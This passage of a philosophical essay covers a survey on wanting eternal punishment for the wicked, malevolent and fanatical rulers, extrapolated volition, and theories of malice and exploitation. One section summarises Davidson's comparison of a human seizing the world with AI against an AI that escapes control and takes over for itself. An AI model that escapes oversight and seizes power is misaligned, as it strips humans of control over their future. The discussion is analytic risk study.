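*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey about something much closer to the worst kind of malice. The researchers questioned 3,082 adults in six countries and kept the 1,084 who met their criteria, dropping people who failed attention checks or gave contradictory answers. They asked whether we should create hell if it didn't exist, so that all evil people would suffer extremely forever. They also asked whether there should be a system that makes people who deserve it feel unbearable pain forever, and whether the respondent would create one.

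The table gives the share of respondents who agreed, answered "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should be in unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves this.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| We should have a system of eternal pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
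| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Random clicking can't easily explain all of this. Three of the seven answers to the question about hell counted as agreement, and "forever" was one of 11 options, so someone choosing at random would meet both conditions only about 4% of the time. But careless people don't click at random, and someone who hurried through the survey by picking the most extreme answer each time would always meet both.

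It is also unclear what respondents meant by "forever". A person may say that Hitler should burn forever without having thought about a punishment lasting thousands or billions of years. The researchers warn that answers to abstract questions like these are unreliable, that translations may differ in meaning, and that people who take online surveys aren't representative of their countries.

Even with these caveats, the answers about numbers are disturbing. More than half of the participants thought that at least 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, deserves unbearable pain forever. A quarter put the share at 7% or more. Respondents probably disagree about who these people are, so fewer of them would want any particular person to suffer than the totals suggest. But a machine that carried out each respondent's wishes separately could end up tormenting a very large number of people.

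Most of those who wanted a hell don't seem to be sadists in the ordinary sense. Wanting one correlated at only 0.25 with scores on a sadism scale, and at between 0.26 and 0.37 with various signs of fanaticism. Religion doesn't fully explain it either, because most people in the British and Chinese samples were atheists or agnostics. Many of these respondents may believe that justice requires such punishment, like the regime that tormented heretics without enjoying it.

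Larger surveys have asked whether people believe in hell, which is a different question. Nearly 57% of Americans think it is a literal place of eternal punishment for some people, according to Christianity Daily's *62% of Americans Believe Jesus Will Return; 57% Believe Hell Is Real*. In an earlier edition of the same survey, covered in ChurchLeaders' *Lifeway Research*, the figure was 59%, and 25% thought that even the smallest sin deserves eternal damnation, up from 18% in 2014. In a separate Pew Research Center poll, described by Christianity Today (2021), 53% of Americans said that people in hell suffer both psychologically and physically.

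People can believe that sinners go to hell and still desperately want them not to, as many parents of unbelieving children do. Most believers would also think it blasphemous for people to build a hell, because judgment belongs to God. The 25% are more worrying than the 57% because they say that people would deserve the punishment, not just that it will happen, though they may still hope for mercy.

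### Why the average matters less than who holds power

If a machine added up everyone's preferences, it would matter how hostile people are on average. But few real governments or companies work like that, and whoever controls a powerful AI may not consult anyone else. The future could then depend on one unkind person, even if the average person is kind.

The risk of disaster depends heavily on whether malevolent people are more likely than others to gain power. Suppose 3% of people would do something terrible with absolute power. If the ruler were chosen by lottery, the chance of disaster would be 3%. If each of these people were ten times as likely to end up in charge as anyone outside the group, the chance would be about 24%.

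Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that people with very high levels of narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others for one's own ends) might be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders. Their reason is that such people want power more than others do and are willing to do more to get it. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to have had very high levels of these traits. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Albert Speer claimed that Hitler repeatedly watched a film of the hanging of the men who had tried to kill him in 1944.

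Ana Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) provide some independent support for this. They combined studies of 11,497 adults and estimated that about 4.5% of people are psychopaths. The figure was about 12.9% in samples from certain professions, such as managers. But the estimates depend heavily on the test. The overall figure was only 1.2% with the test that clinicians use most, which relies partly on criminal behaviour.

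Clinical tests could also miss the most dangerous people. As Althaus and Baumann point out, doctors and prisons mostly deal with people whose impulsiveness gets them into trouble, while a patient and charming sadist may never see a psychiatrist. Such a person would also know not to answer a questionnaire truthfully.

Althaus and Baumann admit several weaknesses in their case. Dictators' personalities are hard to assess long after their deaths, and historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm than in those who did good. Political instability or extremist ideology might explain the atrocities better than the leaders' personalities do. Althaus and Baumann also call the evidence connecting malevolent leaders to lasting damage "fairly weak". They reply that personality probably matters most in dictatorships, and that some leaders of fairly autocratic systems, such as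 Mikhail Gorbachev and Marcus Aurelius, behaved much better than others.

Their evidence also seems stronger for exploitation and domination than for malice. They think the traits that drive people to seek power are mainly Machiavellianism and narcissism, and someone with both may want only obedience and applause. Sadism tends to accompany these traits, so choosing leaders for ambition also selects for some cruelty, but less strongly. Still, a dictator who can live forever and has one enemy he can't forgive could be a catastrophe even if he isn't cruel in most respects.

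*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* blames atrocities more on beliefs than on personalities. It defines fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their views, divide humanity into good and evil, and will use any means to win. By its count, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and fanatical movements and governments were responsible for 69% of the deaths from mass violence in that period. Their followers were often ordinary people looking for meaning, so screening out psychopaths wouldn't have been enough to prevent the violence.

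The count covers only intentional mass killing since 1800, so it leaves out much of the worst exploitation, including the farming of animals and most of the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, each of which killed more than 15 million people. One of the two exceptions in the top ten is King Leopold's rule in the Congo, where the main motive was greed. Deaths are also a poor measure for comparing a future with an empty one, because a victim's suffering ends when he dies. The count does show that people with hostile convictions have repeatedly gained control of large countries.

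Fanatics could also do enormous harm without controlling everything. The world has usually had many powers, and when one regime torments its own subjects, the others may lack the strength or the will to stop it, as they do with North Korea today. If fanatics permanently held just 1% of the resources within reach, they could cause vast suffering, like the hostile 1% in the earlier example of equal shares.

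### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares a person who uses AI to seize the world with an AI that seizes it for itself. In what he describes as a rough research note, he leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad.

Davidson first compares how people and AIs acquired their values. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in our ancestors, and people can still benefit from behaving badly when nobody is looking. Developers can monitor an AI constantly during training and try to reward only good behaviour, and Davidson considered the AI models of early 2025 much kinder and more honest than people. But the comparison should be between the particular people and AIs that would take over. An AI that took over would have escaped human control, which suggests that at least part of its training failed. A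 person who took over would probably be vain and ruthless, since kind people rarely seek that much power.

Davidson thinks the second kind of selection could be very strong. He also thinks sadism and revenge, the motives most likely to lead to vast suffering, are more likely in people than in AIs. An AI with strange values might fill the universe with something worthless, but it would have no grudges. That future would probably be close in value to an empty one, unless the AI had some use for minds that can suffer.

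Davidson's strongest counterargument is that many people with dark traits hurt others as a means to something else. Someone who rules the world and owns everything has much less reason to hurt anyone and might even become generous. This is plausible for exploiters, who also lose a reason to hurt workers when machines replace them, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants revenge. Davidson also worries that future AIs may spend much less of their training learning to be kind and much more learning to complete tasks, so they might care about little else. He thinks such AIs could waste much of the future, though he still expects them to create a lot of value.

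The comparison between human and AI rulers relies on guesses about the character of both. Nobody has observed a person with absolute power over the whole world, and Davidson admits that we know less about the values of future AIs than about those of people. The argument is most useful for distinguishing a future that loses most of its potential value from one that is worse than an empty future, which is a greater risk under a ruler who can hate.

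### The man talked out of revenge

A machine that followed extrapolated volition would act on what people would want after reflection, not on their current grudges. Yudkowsky gives two examples of how reflection could remove hostility. In one, you want revenge on the Capulet family, but you change your mind after somebody talks to you at length about what revenge does to civilisations in the long run. In the other, you think kindness is your reason for wanting to outlaw green shoes, but you drop the idea after you see a printout of your emotions and notice how bitter you are towards people who wear them.

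In both examples, reflection removes the hostile preference because the person already cares about something that conflicts with it. The first man wants a peaceful civilisation more than he wants the Capulets dead. But revenge ruins civilisations mainly by starting feuds, and a powerful enough machine could punish the Capulets without any risk of a feud. If he gave up revenge only to keep the peace, he might now want it again. The second man gives up his wish to ban green shoes because he is ashamed of the bitterness behind it. Someone who looked at the same printout and thought the bitterness was justified would still want the ban.

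Hostility that rests on a factual mistake should be easier to remove. A man who hates his neighbour for poisoning his dog will stop when he learns that the dog died from eating chocolate. Many persecutors have believed absurd things about their victims, such as that they caused plagues or served the devil, and a machine that knew the truth could correct all these beliefs at once. If people want a hell only because they think God does, learning that there is no God, or that God is merciful, would change their minds too.

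Retributive convictions are harder to remove through reflection, because they needn't involve any mistake about facts. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant imagines an island people who are about to disband and scatter. He thinks they must first execute the last murderer in the prison. There will be no society left to protect, so the execution can't deter anyone, and Kant says it should happen because the murderer deserves it. He also thought that a criminal must not be mistreated in ways that degrade the humanity in him. But he had thought about ethics as long and as carefully as almost anyone, and reflection clearly didn't lead him to give up retribution.

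A lifetime of study did not make every theologian more merciful. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* quotes the eighteenth-century preacher Jonathan Edwards, who wrote that "the sight of hell torments will exalt the happiness of the saints forever." Thomas Aquinas held a similar view. Other theologians studied the same texts and concluded that God will eventually save everyone. Perhaps Edwards would have agreed with them if he had known more, but people who start from different convictions may also reach different conclusions, however long they think.

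The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky is an example of the opposite. He opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy about making Hitler suffer, although he doubts that punishment has any place in justice. He still has the wish despite everything he knows about the brain, but he doesn't endorse it. Extrapolated volition would presumably follow the view he endorses, since Yudkowsky includes greater self-control among the things that reflection should bring. It therefore matters whether people endorse their hostile urges. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* notes that some people with malevolent urges would get rid of them if they could, while others are content with them and see empathy as weakness. Nobody knows how many people are in each group.

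Fanatics are another difficulty, because they consider doubt a sin and may refuse to reflect. If humanity spent centuries debating what to do with the future, fanatics could boycott the debate or try to win by force before it ended. A machine that worked out what they would conclude wouldn't need their cooperation, but it would need a rule for which changes of mind count as improvements. A rule based on a fanatic's own standards would leave his views unchanged, because by those standards anyone who stops believing has gone wrong. Using other standards may well remove his hostility, but he could then fairly say that the machine had replaced his values.

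Reflection could also create hostility. Someone with all the machine's information would learn who had cheated, betrayed or lied about her. When East Germans gained access to their secret police files in the early 1990s, Vera Wollenberger, a dissident, discovered that her husband had been informing on her. She divorced him, and said many years later that she had forgiven him. Extrapolation would give everyone this kind of information about everyone else, and some people might not forgive what they learned.

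### What evidence could tell us

No experiment can observe what a person would want with perfect knowledge and unlimited time to think. At best, researchers can give people a little more information or time and see which way their preferences shift.

The longest-running attempt to test this concerns the death penalty. US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in 1972 that most Americans would oppose it if they knew the facts. He made an exception for people who supported it because they wanted retribution, since facts about deterrence or cost wouldn't matter to them. Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar tested his claim in 1976 by giving people essays to read. Support fell among those who read about how the death penalty works in practice, but people who wanted retribution were less likely to change their minds. Robert Bohm later surveyed students before and after a course on the subject.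 Many became less supportive, but when he and Brenda Vogel contacted them again years later, their opinions had largely returned to what they had been before the course.

This fits the pessimistic view quite well, though a semester falls well short of full reflection. The students who drifted back may also have forgotten what they learned, which an extrapolated person wouldn't do.

Another approach is to change a belief that retribution seems to depend on. Azim Shariff and colleagues (2014) gave some students a passage arguing that free will is an illusion, and these students recommended shorter prison sentences for an imaginary killer than the others did. That would be encouraging if free will really is an illusion and reflection would convince people of it. But when Oliver Genschow and colleagues (2023) analysed 145 such experiments, they found little evidence that weakening people's belief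 in free will changes how they behave or judge others. Most of these experiments used short texts that hardly shifted the belief, so a larger shift might still have an effect.

Self-knowledge may be the most promising way for reflection to remove hostile preferences. Kevin Carlsmith, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert (2008) found that people expected to feel better after punishing somebody who had cheated their group, but those who got the chance felt worse than those who didn't, because they kept thinking about the cheat. David Chester and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in eight studies of sadism with 2,255 participants. People with sadistic tendencies enjoyed hurting others while they were doing it, provided they believed the victim suffered, but felt worse afterwards. Learning this gives people who hurt others for pleasure a reason to stop, but not people who punish the wicked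 out of duty, since they never did it to feel better. A powerful machine could also take away that reason by removing the bad feelings and leaving the wish to hurt people.

Brinkley Sharpe and colleagues (2023) found that people with high levels of dark traits disliked those traits less than other people did, but still rated them below the midpoint of the scale on average. If reflection amplifies what people already think of themselves, this suggests that many would choose to be kinder. But a minority may still like themselves as they are, and questionnaires are least reliable for the most manipulative people.

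Researchers could learn more by interviewing the people who said they would create a hell. They could ask whether respondents would change their answer if the sinner turned out to have had a brain tumour, or if they had to name the 80 million people. They could ask again a year later, after respondents had heard the best arguments on both sides. The survey results would be much less frightening if most people gave up the idea within an hour. But if a tenth of them became more certain with every argument, that would be the clearest evidence yet that malice can survive reflection.

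If reflection leaves a tenth of hostile people hostile, whether that is too many depends on how values are aggregated. Suppose that 12% of people have a coefficient of −0.25 towards a woman they think belongs in hell, and everyone else has a coefficient of +0.01. The average is about −0.02, and in a large population her own vote is too small to offset that. If reflection moved nine in ten of the hostile people to +0.01, the average would rise to about +0.007 and a weighted sum would protect her. But 1.2% of people would still be hostile, which is enough to extort everyone else in a parliament whose fallback is a lottery, if Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If a single person ruled the world, she would be safe only if that person wasn't hostile to her.

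## Whether the same suffering is worse when it is used or wanted

So far, hostility has mattered because of what hostile people do. Now suppose hostility doesn't change how much anyone suffers. Cara spends a year in agony, and her life that year is worth −20. In one world, she has a disease that nobody bothers to treat. In another, the agony is a side effect of work she does for Ann. In a third, Ann arranges the agony because she hates Cara. If Cara feels exactly the same in all three, is the third world any worse than the first?

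Real victims often feel worse when the harm is intended. In *The Sting of Intentional Pain* (2008), Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people rated electric shocks as more painful when they believed a partner had chosen to shock them. But this extra suffering already lowers the total. The question here is whether we should subtract anything more once we have counted everything Cara feels.

We can judge the outcome, the act and the motive separately. In *Right Act, Virtuous Motive* (2010), the philosopher Thomas Hurka illustrates the difference between act and motive with Henry Sidgwick's case of a prosecutor who prosecutes a guilty man out of malice. The prosecution prevents further crimes, so it may well be right, although the motive is vicious. Similarly, Ann may have wronged Cara more in the third world, or shown herself to be a worse person, without that world being worse.

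### Smart's deluded sadist

If only welfare counts, the first two worlds are equally bad, and Ann's enjoyment makes the third slightly better. J. J. C. Smart accepted consequences like this in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). He imagines a universe whose only sentient being falsely believes that others exist and are in terrible torment, and is delighted by the thought. Smart considers this universe better than one with nobody in it, and better than one whose only inhabitant grieves over the same imaginary torments, because the sadist is happy and can't harm anyone.

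Smart admits that it is hard not to find the sadist repugnant, but he thinks the feeling is misleading. If somebody had given us an electric shock every time we tasted cheese as children, we would find cheese disgusting, though there is nothing wrong with it. Sadists in our world almost always do harm, so we have learned to recoil from them. If some strange law of psychology made every sadist's schemes backfire and help people, we would like sadists better.

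G. E. Moore had reached the opposite conclusion in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asks us to imagine a universe of only minds absorbed in cruelty, with no prospect of their ever thinking about anything else. He thinks we can't avoid judging it far worse than no universe at all. Since nothing else exists for these minds to damage, their cruelty must be bad in itself.

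Moore gives two reasons to think that we object to the cruelty itself and not just to the victims' pain. If we hold the amount of pain fixed, the situation still seems worse the more somebody enjoys it. Cruelty also seems to him equally odious whether the pain is real or imaginary.

Smart's explanation can account for both judgements, because a torturer who enjoys himself more is more likely to torture again, and a man who loves imaginary torture might go on to torture someone. But explaining how we came to have a feeling doesn't show that it is mistaken. We also learned to dislike pain because it usually accompanies injury, and hardly anyone concludes that pain without injury is fine. Smart doesn't claim to have refuted Moore. He says he has little desire to argue with people who disagree, because there are enough ordinary reasons to abhor sadism in every actual case.

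### Hurka's limit

Hurka developed Moore's idea into a general theory in *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001). He starts with ordinary goods and evils, such as pleasure and pain, and then adds people's attitudes to them. Loving a good or hating an evil is itself good, while loving an evil or hating a good is itself evil. Compassion is therefore good and malice is bad, apart from what they lead people to do.

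The theory applies to more than malice. *Vices as Higher-level Evils* (2001), where Hurka sets out the same account, distinguishes pure vices such as malice, vices of indifference such as callousness, and vices of disproportion such as selfishness. These come close to the motives behind malice, neglect and exploitation. Somebody who ignores Cara's agony, or who cares more about his own small comforts than about her agony, also has an attitude that makes the world somewhat worse.

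Hurka (2014) argues in *Value Theory* that an attitude always matters less than the thing it is about, which limits how much worse an attitude can make the same suffering. Compassion for a man in pain is good, but it can't be as good as his pain is bad. Otherwise a world with the pain and the compassion would be at least as good as a world with neither. In *Virtue, Vice, and Value* he applies the same limit to vices, so enjoying somebody's pain is always less bad than the pain.

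This seems right when we have to choose between the two. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug, which could either stop Cara's pain or stop Ann from enjoying that pain. His choice won't affect how much Cara suffers later. He should obviously give the drug to Cara.

If each person's suffering is enjoyed by one other person, this limit means that malice could make a positive future worse than an empty one only if the total suffering, S, were already more than half the total happiness, H. The badness of the enjoyment is less than S, so the future is worth more than H − 2S. In the exploitation example, with 990 units of happiness and 200 of suffering, adding one malicious onlooker per victim could reduce the total from 790 to just over 590 at worst.

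The more people enjoy the suffering, the more evil their enjoyment adds. Suppose all 90 favoured people enjoy the suffering of all ten victims, and each person's enjoyment is half as bad as that suffering. That adds 90 × 100 = 9,000 units of evil, for a total of −8,210. Fainter malice would add less per person, but with enough people the total can still become ridiculous. If eight billion viewers are mildly amused by one man's toothache, worth −1, and each viewer's amusement is a hundredth as bad as the toothache, their amusement adds 80 million units of evil, which is as bad as four million people suffering like Cara.

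Hurka's reason for the limit suggests a solution. If a large enough crowd's compassion could outweigh a toothache, it would be good that somebody had the toothache. To avoid this, we could require all the attitudes towards one person's pain together to matter less than the pain itself. The same requirement for malice would restore the result that holds when there is only one onlooker. A future with a lot of happiness and little suffering would then stay above zero however many people gloated. In a future that was already terrible, the suffering could count for almost twice as much.

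The philosopher W. D. Ross would have rejected any such limit. Skelton (2024) explains in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good* that Ross thought no amount of pleasure could equal any amount of virtue, and that virtue takes the same priority over avoiding pain. If vice had the same priority, we would have to compare futures by people's characters first, and suffering would only break ties. A future full of virtuous people in agony would then be far better than an empty one. Skelton objects that preventing a great deal of pain seems well worth a small loss of virtue, and anyone who has been in severe pain would probably agree.

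### Whether a sadist's enjoyment can offset anything

The badness of malice may matter less than whether we count the pleasure it brings. Suppose the 90 favoured people have lives worth +10 each apart from any cruelty, and each gets another 5 from watching ten victims suffer at −120 each. For simplicity, suppose each spectator's malice is worth −8.

| How we count the enjoyment | Total |
|---|---|
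| As ordinary pleasure | +150 |
| Not at all | −300 |
| As good because it is pleasure and bad because it is malicious | −570 |
| Only as bad | −1,020 |

The innocent happiness comes to 900 and the suffering to 1,200, so this future is better than an empty one only if the spectators' enjoyment makes up the difference. Many people who are willing to add up welfare would object to that. They need only deny that enjoying torture can help to compensate for it, and they can do so without thinking malice is an evil in itself.

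Hurka accepts the third row's way of counting. He thinks malicious pleasure is good as pleasure, but that the badness of the malice usually outweighs this good. He allows exceptions for intense pleasure in somebody's mild distress, as when people laugh at a slightly cruel joke. A theory that condemned most comedy would be hard to believe, so these exceptions seem sensible.

He also has a technical argument against the view that pleasure in an evil isn't good at all. On this view, we first work out what is evil, then count a pleasure as good only if it isn't about any of those things. But suppose Ann is happy, Ben is pained by her happiness out of envy, and Cara enjoys Ben's pain. Ben's envious pain is evil because Ann's pleasure is good. So we can't finish the list of evils until we know which pleasures are good, which on this view we can't know until the list is finished.

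*The Unusual Logic of Hurka's Recursive Account* (Hiller 2012) shows how to avoid the circle. We start with pleasures that aren't about anybody's pleasure or pain, such as the taste of chocolate, and call those good. Ann's pleasure in chocolate is then good, so Ben's pain at her pleasure is evil, so Cara's pleasure in Ben's pain is evil too. Each judgement depends only on earlier ones. The fourth row of the table is therefore at least consistent, and we have to choose between it and the other rows on their merits.

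If the origin of suffering can change its value, it could also make suffering less bad. Moore thought that adding pain to a vicious state of mind tends to improve the combination slightly, although the pain itself still counts as an evil. Ross thought that happiness in proportion to merit is good in itself. A persecutor could accept such ideas and claim that the heretics' torment is less bad than it looks, or even good, because they deserve it. Anyone who thinks that desert matters would then have to argue with him partly about what heretics deserve, while someone who counts only welfare could reject his claim without discussing that.

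### Using people as means

Many people find exploitation worse than neglect even when the victims suffer equally. The best-known reason comes from Immanuel Kant, who wrote in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that we must never treat people merely as means. The word "merely" matters because we can use people as means without wronging them. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get home, but the driver agreed to the trip, and the passenger would presumably stop the car if the driver had a heart attack.

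Derek Parfit examined the ban in *On What Matters* (2011) by comparing two scientists who experiment on animals. One uses whatever method works best, however painful, while the other uses only painless methods, although they work less well. Both use the animals, but only the first treats them merely as means, because concern for the animals limits what the second is willing to do. By this standard, an owner who would pay to spare a sentient program pain isn't treating it merely as a means, and one who would never consider paying is.

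Parfit doubts that this tells us much about which acts are wrong. He imagines a gangster who sees a coffee seller as no more than a vending machine and would rob him if it were worth the trouble. It isn't, so the gangster pays for his coffee. He has treated the seller merely as a means, and his attitude is badly wrong, but buying the coffee wasn't wrong. Parfit thinks the terrible cases are wrong mostly because of what people do to their victims.

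Warren Quinn's 1989 version is more helpful for our three harms. Quinn holds that harming people is harder to justify when we deliberately involve them in our plans, and he divides such cases in two. In opportunistic agency, we harm people to profit from their presence, as a slave owner does. In eliminative agency, we harm them to remove an obstacle they present, as when a settler kills people for their land. The distinction closely matches the question of whether the favoured would lose anything if the disfavoured vanished. Quinn suggests that opportunistic harm may be harder to justify than eliminative harm.

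In one of Quinn's examples, two policies have almost the same outcome. A new disease is spreading, and there are too few resources to treat everyone. Under the first policy, doctors treat the patients who are easiest to cure and leave the stubborn cases untreated. Under the second, they leave the stubborn cases untreated to watch how the disease develops, and what they learn does as much good in the long run. The same patients go without treatment under both policies, and nobody asks for their consent. Quinn thinks the second policy is harder to justify because the doctors are using the untreated patients.

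Most people probably agree, but this is a judgement about what the doctors may do. It doesn't show that the second hospital contains more evil than the first. If being used were just another bad thing, like a broken leg, we ought to use one person whenever that would stop five others from being used. People who believe in bans of this kind usually deny that. Hurka notes that, on such views, it can be wrong to kill one innocent person even if that would save five others and have the best overall outcome.

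So one can think that exploitation wrongs people in a way that neglect doesn't, and still count 50 workers at −20 as just as bad as 50 untreated patients at −20. Someone could insist that being used is also bad for the victim, even if she never finds out, but they would then need to say how bad. Unless this extra harm is very large compared with what the workers suffer, it changes the threshold in the earlier examples only slightly.

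### Can a deal be worse than doing nothing?

Some exploitation arguably can't be worse than neglect. Suppose Cara is hungry, and her life is at −10. Ann has no duty to help her and could walk past. Instead, Ann offers her a miserable job that would raise Cara's life to −5 and earn Ann a large profit. Cara accepts. Ann could have paid good wages, which would have raised Cara's life to +3, and still made some money. Ann seems to be exploiting Cara, but Cara is better off than if Ann had ignored her.

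Alan Wertheimer discusses this puzzle in *Exploitation* (1996) and calls the principle behind it the nonworseness claim. We can set out the argument as follows:

1. Ann may permissibly leave Cara alone.
2. The deal makes both of them better off than if Ann had left Cara alone.
3. Cara freely consents to it.
4. It harms nobody else.
5. A deal that meets these conditions can't be morally worse than leaving Cara alone.

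So if leaving her alone is permissible, Ann can't be doing anything worse by offering the job.

The first premise is often false. In a 1903 English case, *The Port Caledonia and The Anna*, a ship was in danger and the master of a tug demanded "£1,000 or no rope". The ship's captain agreed, but the court later cut the payment to £200. The tug's offer was better for the ship than no rope, but if lives were at risk, the tug's master may have had no right to sail away. Similarly, if Cara is hungry because Ann's family took her land, Ann owes her something before any bargaining starts.

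The fifth premise can also be disputed. In *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017), Joe Horton describes a case in which a building is about to crush two children. You can save one or both, but either way you will lose your arms. It is permissible to save neither, because that is too much to ask of you. But if you make the sacrifice, it would be wrong to save only one, since saving the other requires no further sacrifice. An option can therefore be wrong even though it is better for somebody than a permissible one. Ann might likewise be free to walk past, but obliged to offer decent terms if she hires Cara at all.

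Another objection is that governments could reasonably ban deals like the miserable job even if no single deal were worse than nothing. Under a ban, some employers would offer decent jobs instead and others would hire nobody. The miserable job is worth 5 units to a worker like Cara and the decent one is worth 13, so the ban would help workers on average if more than about 38% of employers switched.

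None of these objections shows that the deal makes the outcome worse than neglect would. Saving one child is better for the world than saving neither. Where the premises hold, exploitation leaves the total higher than neglect does. The total may still be below zero, because Cara at −5 is better off than she was but worse off than if she didn't exist.

The premises don't hold for the victims who matter most here. Slaves and chickens can't refuse. An owner could write an artificial mind that sincerely agreed to anything, so its consent would show only what the owner had wanted. He also can't claim to have rescued it from something worse, because it would never have existed without him. If its life is not worth living, he has added a bad life to the world.

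### Malice as an evil and malice as a cause

Malice might make a future worse because it is bad in itself, or because it causes more suffering. Under Hurka's limit and its extension to crowds, the malice itself can at most double the badness of what Cara goes through, from −20 to almost −40. The suffering it causes has no such limit, because a machine that wants her to suffer will look for ways to turn −20 into −2,000, and then perhaps for more people like her.

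The comparison with an empty future therefore depends mainly on the suffering that malice causes. Smart can accept this as readily as Moore, because he counts the 2,000 units in full without needing a theory of vice. Someone can even think malice is the main danger while believing that hateful thoughts are harmless in themselves.

Smart and Moore would disagree about a future that satisfied the persecutors without hurting anyone. Suppose a designer bans real torment, and the machine gives a billion persecutors convincing dummies that feel nothing. The persecutors never find out, spend most of their time tormenting the dummies, and each have a welfare of +10. Smart would value this future at +10 billion. We can't use Hurka's limit to judge it until we decide whether the limit applies to the actual suffering, which is zero, or to the suffering the persecutors imagine. Moore says that cruelty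 is no less odious when the pain is imaginary, so he would probably think it better if none of the persecutors existed.
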